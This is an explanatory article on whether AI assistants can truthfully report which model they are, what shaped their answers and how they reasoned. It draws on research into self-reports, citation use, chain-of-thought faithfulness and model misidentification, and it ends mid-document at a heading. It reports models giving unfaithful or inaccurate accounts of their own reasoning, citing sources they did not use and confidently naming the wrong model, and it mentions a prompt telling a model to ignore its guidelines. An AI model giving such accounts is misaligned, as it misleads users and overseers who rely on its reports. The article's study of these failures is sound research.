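# Whether AI systems can be required to answer questions about their origin, training influences and reasoning steps

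## What is being asked, and how a language model answers questions about itself

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude questions about the assistants themselves. Suppose an assistant tells a cat owner that peace lilies are poisonous to cats. Before throwing out the plant, the owner wants to know which model this is and who made it, whose writing and expertise the answer rests on, and how the assistant reached it. These questions are about origin, training influence and reasoning, and the true answer to each depends on a different kind of fact.

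Whether anyone can require an AI system to answer these questions depends on whether anyone or anything can produce a true answer, and whether anyone else can check it. An assistant will usually produce something that sounds like an answer. This doesn't show that a true answer is available or that anyone could check it, because a self-report (any statement a model makes about itself, how it was made or how it reached an answer) can sound right without depending on the facts it describes.

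The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, draws similar distinctions in *What goes into an explanation?*, its guidance for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. A "responsibility" explanation covers who developed and runs the system, a "data" explanation covers the data used, and a "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision. The ICO also separates explaining a process (how people designed and ran the system) from explaining an outcome (one particular decision). Explanations of the process cover training data, and explanations of the outcome cover the input data used in the decision. The cat owner's question about expertise falls between the two because it concerns both training data and one particular answer.

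### From training text to a file of numbers

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build it in two phases. In pretraining, by far the larger phase, the network processes an enormous amount of text and guesses what comes next. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early guesses are close to random. The training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to make better guesses more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences.

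Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, points out that a model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first continue the next-token training on example dialogues in which a user asks something and an assistant answers well. People then compare pairs of candidate answers and pick the better one, and developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people picked. For tasks with a checkable result, such as a maths problem, a program can score the answers instead.

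Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI has released the data from every stage. The institute pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of material selected to strengthen maths, code and general knowledge, then on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they can handle. Post-training began only after that. For the previous generation, OLMo 2, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) puts the post-training sets at 939,000 example dialogues, 378,000 preference comparisons and 29,900 reward tasks. Šekrst puts the dialogues at around 0.6 billion tokens and pretraining at 4 trillion, a ratio of roughly one to 6,700.

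Much of what an assistant says about itself comes from the small amount of training data used after pretraining. Šekrst counted phrases in the training data of OLMo 2 and of an older open family, Pythia, and found that the stock denial of consciousness was nearly absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues. The models in that study had at most 1.4 billion weights, so the result may not apply in detail to commercial assistants. Those assistants are still trained by the same kind of procedure, in which raters compare texts and nobody checks a self-description against the model's internal state.

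A trained model consists of its weights and the code to run them. The weights contain no list of sources and no record of which document changed which number. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to data and AI* (2024) that a finished model "does not retain access to data analyzed in training". Models do occasionally repeat training text, mostly text that appeared many times, so OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of their training data is too strong, as OpenAI partly concedes in the 2024 piece. *Extracting alignment data in open models* reports that OLMo 2 reproduced post-training examples when given only the markers that open a user's turn. Even so, a memorised passage has no label showing which file it came from. The running model cannot access any copy of the dataset that the developer still stores. Such a copy may not exist, since OpenAI undertakes to keep training data only for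 as long as its purposes reasonably require.

### What the model has to work with when it answers

When the cat owner types a question, the reply depends on the model's weights and on the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response" and distinguishes it from the training corpus. The context includes the owner's messages, the assistant's earlier replies, any documents fetched by a search, and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the company that operates the assistant. As the network processes the context, it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers specific to that text. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and this reasoning becomes part of the context.

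The weights can contain facts about a model's origin if the example dialogues included its name, but the context is a better place for them. In the English system prompt reproduced on the French-language page *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic tells the model that it is Claude Opus 5. According to the same prompt, the user may have switched models partway through, so earlier messages under another name could be accurate. The user may also have selected a different model, Claude Fable 5, and had the query rerouted by a safety mechanism. The model could not have learned these facts in training, because they vary from one conversation to the next. Even the name can be absent from the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights released under two names, with different safeguards.

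The user therefore depends on text that the operator wrote and may not have published. In September 2026 the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a set of rules that does not appear in Anthropic's published prompt. Claude replied that further instructions follow the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. Willison accepted this, and it is quite likely true, but users have no published text to check it against.

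Nothing comparable helps with training influence. The documents that led the model to associate peace lilies with sick cats affected its weights, and through them its activations, but neither identifies the documents. If the owner asks whose expertise the answer is based on, the assistant may well mention vets and poison-control centres. This is a sensible guess about where such facts usually appear, and a person who had never used the model could make it too. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) describes an alternative that developers could use, source-aware training, in which a model learns to associate knowledge with document identifiers during pretraining and to cite them afterwards. But most approaches to attributing answers to trained-in knowledge (72% in that survey) leave the architecture and training data unchanged.

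The relevant facts about the model's reasoning are in its activations at the moment it wrote "poisonous". When the owner later asks how it reached that answer, the network is processing a longer text. It reuses or recomputes activations for the earlier words, so some trace of the original computation may still be accessible, but only experiments can show whether a model can report it. A written chain of thought is easier to consult if it is still in the context. Anthropic's newer models keep earlier reasoning there by default. With older ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's software removes it before the next turn, so the model has to explain its answer without being able to read that reasoning. Even when the written reasoning is kept, it may not be what produced the answer.

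### Four possible answerers

A tool can answer in the model's place by estimating which training examples an output depends on. This is called training data attribution, and it requires both the model's weights and its training data. Anyone can attempt it with Olmo 3, because Ettinger and colleagues released both, but with a closed commercial model only the developer can do so. The results need careful interpretation in either case. *DataDignity* (2026) presents a tool that ranks candidate source documents for a given answer, and cautions that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". For the cat owner, such a tool might find a veterinary page that states the same fact about peace lilies. The page would support the answer, but finding it would not show whether the model would have answered differently without it.

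The developer can also publish documents. These work well for questions about origin, since the company knows what it released and when, but they describe training only in general terms. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, drawn from web crawls, licensed datasets, some users' chats, AI-generated material and acquired physical texts. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names crawled, the company lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net". OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". A cat owner could not learn from either document whose page on houseplants mattered,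 and an outsider without the data cannot check either one.

The newest candidate is a separate model that reads the first model's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe this method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They train one copy of a model, the activation verbaliser, to describe an activation in ordinary language, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training gives a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. In one test, the model was partway through a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the running model, which changed the rhyme about half the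 time.

So the descriptions have some connection to what the model writes next. They also contain inventions. For the same couplet, the verbaliser's description mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and do not rely on single claims, as the company explains in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). *Activation Oracles* (2025), a related paper, trains models to answer arbitrary questions about activations, which is closer to what the cat owner wants. Someone still has to extract the activations, which users of commercial chat services cannot do.

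### Why a web citation is an easier case

Many assistants now search the web, so the cat owner may get a reply with a link to a veterinary site. The link doesn't answer the question about expertise, though it can look like an answer. The model can copy the page's address because the page is in its context, and the owner can open it, but the training documents are not in the context and the owner gets no link to them. Research has mostly studied attribution to supplied documents, which is easier. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, those studies began in early 2022, and the first attempt at attribution to trained-in knowledge came only in the third quarter of 2023.

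Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with fetched documents, but even then a document can support an answer without having produced it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model may write an answer it already has from training, then look for a passage that agrees and cite it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often answers come from memory. They changed a fact, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Giving the altered fact showed that the model had used the passages, while giving the original showed that it had used its memory. Across six open models of up to 14.8 billion weights, between 1.2% and 15.7% of testable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of those claims, about as often as to the rest, and software that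 checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory.

The rates depend on how far-fetched the altered date is. For one mid-sized model, Abbas and colleagues measured a rate of 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century.

Deployed products also have the cruder problem of answering from sources they have not opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered from search-result snippets without opening any page in 53.6% of the episodes where it searched. In one case, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over as chief executive of PayPal, it confirmed that Alex Chriss held the post and cited an old article on PayPal's own site. When the researchers gave Luna and six open-weight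 configurations a fixed set of search results, between 1.0% and 9.4% of answers cited a page that contradicted them. A reader could catch this kind of error by comparing the answer with the linked page.

Checking whether a web page influenced an answer, rather than whether it supports the answer, requires running the model again without the page. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) recommends such reruns where the stakes are high, even for models trained to declare which outside information they relied on, because the declarations still include some information the model didn't use and omit some that it did. Rerunning a model without a web page costs little, but the same test for a training document would require building the model again without that document. Building the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 once took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ettinger and colleagues put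 the cost at $2.75 million.

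## When a statement about oneself counts as evidence

Suppose a cat owner asks an assistant whose expertise its answer about peace lilies rests on, and the assistant mentions vets. The reply may be correct and will probably convince the owner. But if the assistant would have mentioned vets whatever its training data contained, the reply is no evidence of what shaped the answer. A self-report can be true, plausible, faithful or complete, and having one of these properties is often little evidence that it has the others.

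### True, plausible, faithful, complete

Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished faithful from plausible explanations in 2020, in work on interpreting language software. According to the summary in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), a faithful explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, while a plausible one merely sounds reasonable to people. A lucky guess can also match the real process, so faithfulness should further require that a different cause would have led to a different report. A report is true if what it states is the case, and complete if it omits nothing that influenced the answer.

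Suppose the owner's question included the remark "my sister thinks they're poisonous". Suppose also that two things produced the answer: the sister's remark, and a weak association between lilies and sick cats that the model picked up in training. Without the remark, the model would have said it wasn't sure. The owner asks for an explanation, and the assistant could give any of these:

- "I compared the plant's toxicity data with the weight of a typical cat." This is plausible and nothing else, because no such comparison took place.
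- "Something a relative of yours said influenced this answer." Imagine that a faulty template prints this line under every answer the assistant gives. Here it happens to be true. It is also incomplete, it would have appeared without the sister, and an owner who has seen it under a pasta recipe won't believe it.
- "Every word you typed and every document in my training data influenced this answer equally." The list includes both real causes, so it is complete. It is also false (the influences were not equal), unconvincing, and the same for every question.
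- "Your sister's view tipped it." If this explanation disappears when the owner deletes the remark, it is faithful. It leaves out the association from training, and an owner who expected toxicology may find it hard to believe.

A report that faithfully describes what produced an answer must also be true about it. But faithfulness doesn't guarantee plausibility, or follow from it. This matters for assistants because raters in post-training can reward an explanation for being plausible, but not for being faithful.

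### Reference and causation

Šekrst takes from philosophy two conditions that a machine's statement about itself must meet to count as evidence. The reference condition is that "I" refers to the system making the statement. The causation condition is that the fact or state described helped cause the statement. When someone tells you it is raining, their statement is evidence of rain partly because the rain helped cause them to say so. A recording of someone sincerely saying the same thing on another day is not evidence about today's weather.

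A report can be caused by the state it describes and still be inaccurate. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, its reading still depends on the temperature, and you can learn a lot from it. The natural check is whether the report would have changed if the state had been different and the prompt had stayed the same.

Suppose company X uses example dialogues to train a model to say "I was made by company X". The sentence is true, and "I" reasonably refers to the system that is answering. But if company Y copies those dialogues, forgets to edit them, and trains its own model on them, Y's model will produce the same sentence, and it will be false. Both models produce the sentence because of the dialogues, which correctly identify the maker of X's model only because somebody at company X knew the facts and wrote them down.

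The model's statement is therefore about as reliable as a label on a tin, which is usually right because the people who print it usually know what is in the tin and have reasons not to lie. But asking the model adds no independent check, because a user who believes its answer is trusting the developer and could do so more directly by reading the developer's website.

Šekrst's experiments concern statements about consciousness and inner life, so applying the conditions to statements about a model's maker extends the study. But statements about the maker can enter a model by the same route, which the study traces in unusual detail.

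### Where the sentences came from

Šekrst used Pythia and OLMo 2 because their developers released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The study covers 34 pretraining checkpoints from a Pythia model and 32 from an OLMo 2 model, along with three later versions of OLMo 2 from successive stages of post-training. Šekrst tested each checkpoint and later version on ten statements, such as "I am conscious" and "I am afraid of being shut down", in five framings. These included a plain question, a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question, and the plain question asked after telling the model that it had no inner life at all. With 25 samples for each combination and some further prompts for the post-trained versions, the study produced about 90,000 continuations.

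Pythia's training text dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. The model described itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read all 62 and found that they were accidents of wording. OLMo 2's pretraining text does contain chatbot transcripts, and Šekrst expected the model to pick up the standard disclaimers from them, but that prediction failed. The pretrained OLMo 2 learned to write about chatbots but seldom answered a plain question as one. Of its first-person statements about being an AI, 74% came in the story framing.

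The phrase counts mentioned earlier explain why. The table gives them as occurrences per billion tokens. The OLMo 2 pretraining column is approximate because Šekrst counted phrases in a closely related dataset.

| Phrase | Pythia pretraining | OLMo 2 pretraining | OLMo 2 example dialogues | OLMo 2 preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
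| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"I am an AI" is true when a model says it, but the model learned to say it through training, just as it learned the contested statements about itself. The share of OLMo 2's continuations containing a first-person statement about being an AI rose from 1.8% to 31.1% after the model was trained on the example dialogues. Preference training then lowered the rate at which it claimed an inner life in reply to plain questions from 25.2% to 12.4%.

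The finished assistant's answers still depended heavily on how Šekrst put the question. The assistant said no in 23 of 25 samples when asked "Are you conscious?", but yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 samples, with details such as birdsong and jogging.

The chat format had the largest effect. Chat software wraps each message in markers, which users never see, to show whose turn it is. When Šekrst gave the finished assistant the same prompts as raw text, without the markers, the share of continuations with a first-person statement about being an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Claims of an inner life in reply to plain questions rose from 8.0% to 32.4%, close to the 30.0% for the model before any post-training. Raw text is unusual input for a chat model, so some of the change may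 reflect confusion. Even so, removing the markers clearly changed how often the model claimed an inner life, and it is hard to see how it could have changed whether the model had one.

Šekrst's conclusion is narrower than these results might suggest. Models that have only been pretrained fail the reference condition because their "I" refers to whichever character the text calls for. Šekrst does not argue that finished assistants fail this condition, and describes the causation condition as "not met" for them, which is a weaker claim than saying it has been refuted. Tracing a sentence to the example dialogues explains its form, but an internal state could still influence when the model produces it. People also learn from others how to talk about feelings, and their reports count as evidence because there are independent signs that the reports depend on their states. For example, the reports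 vary with the strength of a stimulus and stop under anaesthesia.

To show that a model's report about an internal state is evidence of that state, a researcher would have to identify the state by some means other than the model's reports, change it while keeping the prompt fixed, and find that the report changes to match. Some introspection experiments have done this, but unreliably and only for a narrow range of states. Until someone does it for consciousness, a model's trained denial that it is conscious is as weak as evidence as a trained claim that it is. This also applies when a company cites its model's denial as reassurance, because the denial reflects the company's own training data.

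All of Šekrst's models were small, with 0.41 to 1.4 billion weights, and outsiders can't repeat the trace on a commercial assistant without its training data and checkpoints. But Šekrst cites a survey by Skylar DeTure that found trained denials of consciousness across 115 models from more than 25 providers, so the behaviour isn't limited to small models.

Szeider tested larger models by changing the wording around a task while keeping its facts the same. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With every action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 to 7. One tool was described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the model to a neutral baseline, but it did nothing. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description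 had much less effect.

In a follow-up, Szeider told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. The effect persisted in two of the four models. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how the task is going. As Szeider acknowledges, they might still track some internal state that changes when a model reads a soothing description.

### People misreport their reasons too

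Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often misreport the reasons for their choices, and it would be unfair to hold models to a higher standard. The best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) took place in a shop, where the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

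People also report influences that were not there. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

Both errors appeared in an experiment on word association. Eighty-one students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students talked about how well known the brand was, or about the box. When the researchers asked about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. For each target word, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number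 who had actually been influenced. The results ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words no student reported the real influence, and for others far more students reported an influence than were estimated to have experienced it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons usually judge which causes would be plausible instead of remembering the process. This would explain why they are sometimes right. In one study, women read a job application in which the researchers had varied five details, such as the applicant's looks and academic record, and then said how each detail had affected their judgement of her. For her intelligence, their reports correlated almost perfectly with the real effects (0.94), but people who had seen only a short description of each detail did just as well (0.98). For how much they liked her, the women's reports had a correlation of −0.31 with the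 real effects, and the other group was about as wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter criterion, under which a report counts as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the one an outsider could give from a general description. The assistant that credits vets fails this test even if its report is correct.

Nisbett and Wilson list several weaknesses in these studies. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The effects show up only in comparisons across groups of people, so nobody can say which shopper chose a pair because of where it lay.

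In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. Participants noticed at once in 46 of 354 swapped trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when later reports were included. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which trials were swapped, found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

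Some people cited features that only the wrong face had. This is confabulation, a sincere-sounding explanation that someone makes up afterwards without access to the real cause. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really picked, so traces of the original choice sometimes survived. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out that people noticed the swap and were too embarrassed to mention it. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

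In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) gave the most careful defence of asking people about their own thinking. They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to while it is still in short-term memory. Reports go wrong when researchers ask about something a person never attended to, ask too late, or ask for a generalisation, because the person then has to infer an answer. Many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review were like this. For example, people asked why they took more electric shocks than average could not find that comparison in any memory of their own thoughts.

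People describe a rule much more accurately when they state it while using it. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon discuss, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also separate completeness from accuracy. People leave things out, especially steps that practice has made automatic, but the omissions do not discredit what they do mention.

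The argument that thinking aloud is reliable rests on evidence about human memory, so it does not automatically apply to language models. A chain of thought looks a lot like a person thinking aloud, but experiments would have to show whether it is reliable for the same reason.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a study similar to the job-application study, but on language models. Four models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, policies or software products and named the attribute that had mattered most. The options differed in four attributes, such as safety and efficacy. Freedman and Toni worked out how much weight each model gave to each attribute from its earlier choices. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were choosing systematically. But the models named the attribute that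 the weights indicated in only 61.0% of cases.

Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice. The top-scoring attribute matched the weights 61.3% of the time. By Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, the explanation given with the choice showed no sign of special access. The comparison is imperfect because the outsider is another copy of the same model. The weights are also only estimates of what drove each choice, so some mismatches may come from errors in the estimates.

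### The counterfactual test

The experiments on people worked because the researchers controlled the cause. They knew that the stockings were identical and that they had swapped the photographs. The same approach gives a general procedure for testing a model's explanations, known as a counterfactual test:

1. Choose one possible cause, such as the sister's remark. Ask the question with the remark included, and record both the answer and the explanation.
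2. Delete the remark, leave every other word as it was, and ask again. Models choose words partly at random, so run both versions several times.
3. If deleting the remark changes the answer, count the remark as an influence.
4. Check whether the explanation named the remark as a reason.

Researchers have used planted hints in this way to test chains of thought. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each contain a hint, and the hint influences 40 of the answers.

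| | Explanation mentions the hint | Explanation leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint influenced the answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Hint did not influence the answer | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The model reported 10 of the 40 real influences, a share of 0.25. It correctly left the hint out of 54 of the 60 other explanations, a share of 0.90. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

(0.25 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.575

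Guessing scores 0.50, so this model does only slightly better than chance. Simpler measures make it look better. The model was right about the hint in 64 cases out of 100, but a model that never mentioned hints would be right in 60. Such a model would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50, as would one that mentioned the hint every time. Nisbett and Wilson's ratio has a different weakness, because wrong mentions of the hint increase it. If the model had wrongly mentioned the hint in 30 cases instead of 6, then 40 explanations would mention it and the hint would have influenced 40 answers. The ratio would be 100%, even though three-quarters of the mentions would be wrong.

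The table also shows how much a reader should conclude from a single explanation. Before the reader sees it, the chance that the hint influenced the answer is 40%. If the explanation mentions the hint, the chance rises to 10 in 16, or about 63%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 30 in 84, or about 36%. A reader should therefore give some weight to this model's admissions but almost none to its silence, which is roughly what Ericsson and Simon would advise about people.

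A counterfactual test covers only the causes that someone thought to vary, so it can show that an explanation is incomplete but never that it is complete. It can also miss a cause when another would have produced the same answer. Suppose the model's association between lilies and sick cats had been strong enough to produce "poisonous" without the sister's remark. Deleting the remark would then not change the answer, and the test would count any mention of the sister as a false report, even if the model had used what she said. Experimenters can reduce this problem by planting hints that point to a wrong answer, which the model would be unlikely to reach from its own knowledge.

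## Origin: whether a model can say which model it is and who made it

The cat owner's first question, which model this is and who made it, can refer to the model's maker, version, lineage or service. The maker is the company that trained the model. The version is the exact release, such as Claude Opus 5 rather than Claude Opus 5.5. The lineage is the set of earlier models it was built from. Developers often take somebody else's finished model and train it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), or train a new model on the outputs of an existing one (distillation). The service is the system producing the replies, which may not be the one the owner chose or paid for.

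A pet-care app could build an assistant by fine-tuning another company's model, sell it under its own brand, and send half its traffic to a cheaper model from a third company. The question "Who made you?" would then have several true answers, and the assistant might give none of them.

### What models say when asked

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 current models "What model are you?" ten times each. They sent the question through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send requests to a model, and compared each reply with the model they had requested.

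| What the reply named | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model | 20 | 8.0% |
| The right generation or series | 32 | 12.8% |
| Only the right maker or family | 109 | 43.6% |
| Another model from the same maker | 26 | 10.4% |
| A model from a different maker | 63 | 25.2% |

Only 8.0% of the replies gave the exact model, while 56.4% were partly right and 35.6% were wrong. Far more replies, 74.8%, indicated the right company. That figure is the sum of every row except the last.

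All 20 exact answers came from two models, Gemini-3.7-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Others were just as consistent but wrong. Claude-Sonnet-5's answer was GPT-5 all ten times, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was gpt-4o-mini all ten times, so repeating the question would only make an owner more confident in a false answer. Since most models repeat their answers like this, the test is closer to 25 independent observations than to 250, and a different selection of models could change the percentages a lot.

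### Where a model gets its name

A model can take its name from the system prompt, from post-training examples, or from text that other assistants wrote. The system prompt is the best source because the operator can edit it whenever the model changes. In some quick experiments, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, removed the system prompt and asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were. They named the right family but could not identify their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for example) or version, both of which the system prompt includes in an ordinary chat. Variengien also gave models web access and let them run code to test their own abilities. What they said about their identity barely changed, and when it did, it was mostly because they found out when their training data ended and assumed they were a later release, which an outsider could also infer.

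Without a system prompt, a model can identify itself by a name it takes from the question. When Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, both answered that they were Claude 2.0.

Software that sits between the user and the model is another source of error. In the forum post *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), a user of the programming tool Antigravity had selected Claude Opus 4.5, but the model said it was Claude Sonnet 4. The user wanted to know whether the tool had switched models and how to check. The model's answer isn't enough to tell, because it could have come from a real switch or from Opus running with a missing or outdated system prompt.

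Developers can also train a self-description into the weights. For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers generated 1,200 short dialogues for each of five self-conceptions. Each dialogue pairs a question about identity with an answer that fits the self-conception, and has no system prompt, so the model must learn the answer. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that a model's "self", to the extent it has one, is mainly the Assistant character that post-training shapes. On that view, a trained-in name is one of the character's traits.

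Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, attribute models' wrong answers about their names mainly to fine-tuning that failed to teach the right one. One of their examples is GPT-4, whose replies to API users gave its name as GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, probably because text from before its release would have mentioned its predecessors far more often. Fine-tuning examples that give only the family name will also produce vague answers. This may be why 39 of the 40 replies from the four Qwen models that Yan and colleagues tested gave only the name "Qwen".

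If post-training hasn't taught a model how to answer a question about its identity, the model draws on what its training text contains about assistants, and much of that text concerns other companies' products. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, nearly all early models called themselves ChatGPT because the text offered no other example of an AI assistant. In the post's test of 102 models, each given 32 different prompts without a system prompt, 38 named another model at least once (the post's introduction says 36). Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so 39% of the time and once introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong name only in Chinese, answering ChatGPT to one prompt and DeepSeek to another.

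### Why a rival's name doesn't prove copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling Claude. Kimi K2.5's claim to be Claude does not prove that Moonshot did so. If such claims were proof, the table above would also show that Anthropic copied OpenAI, and it would clear MiniMax, whose M3 model named itself correctly every time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleged more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Unlike a chatbot's statement about its identity, account records can show that someone collected Claude's outputs on a large scale.

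In an earlier dispute, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI had developed it and gave a user a link to OpenAI's developer site. Some people suspected that Spark was a rebranded ChatGPT, but iFlytek blamed public datasets that many developers share. Li and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on 27 models, seven of which showed confusion about their identity. They concluded that the confusion came from hallucination and not from reuse of someone else's model, because the confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of other models, while versions of the same model produced similar outputs.

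This is good evidence that none of the seven was a renamed copy. It is weaker evidence against distillation, because a model trained on a rival's chats could pick up the rival's name without its outputs becoming similar overall.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, questioned 16 models indirectly and used another model to judge the conversations. The tested models directly stated a wrong identity in 0% to 82% of their conversations, most often naming OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as their maker. Krishna and Jain describe these results as correlational and not as concrete evidence of distillation. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for Kimi K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. They suspect that the developers trained the newer models to give their own identity more consistently. If so, the training changed the models' answers but not their origins, and a model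 that always gives its own name could still have been distilled from another.

### Identifying a model by its behaviour

An outsider can often identify a model that misidentifies itself. Yan and colleagues gave the same 25 models multiple-choice questions about preferences, such as which colour of the rainbow to pick, and recorded how often each model chose each option. They then matched new answers against these records. With ten questions, they identified the right model 99.0% of the time on average. They identified Claude-Sonnet-5 in every trial, although that model had never given its own name.

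These self-reports fail Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, because the outsider was more accurate by 91 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the outsider chose from a list of 25 and the models had to name themselves without one. Still, the answers clearly contain information about a model's identity that its self-reports do not.

A behavioural match shows that a service acts like a reference model, so the tester first needs answers known to come from that model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this kind of matching to audit "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, and found that substitution was widespread among those it audited. It recommends sending at least 24 test questions and flagging a reseller if its answers are more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as the official service's own answers are, or if they match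 another model better.

A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, which no single response would reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by scoring each response for how surprising it would be if the claimed model had written it. The less probable the text, the higher its surprisal:

excess surprisal = (surprisal of the response − average surprisal) / standard deviation

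Suppose the claimed model's own responses have an average surprisal of 200 with a standard deviation of 15. A response with a surprisal of 260 then scores (260 − 200) / 15 = 4, which would be very unusual for that model. Honest providers also change settings such as the system prompt or the temperature, which controls how random the word choices are. Those changes shift the scores of the whole batch together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that stay improbable at every temperature. The auditor needs the claimed model's probabilities to compute these scores, so the method suits open models better than closed ones. The auditor also needs more responses when the provider substitutes less often.

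### Tracing descent through the weights

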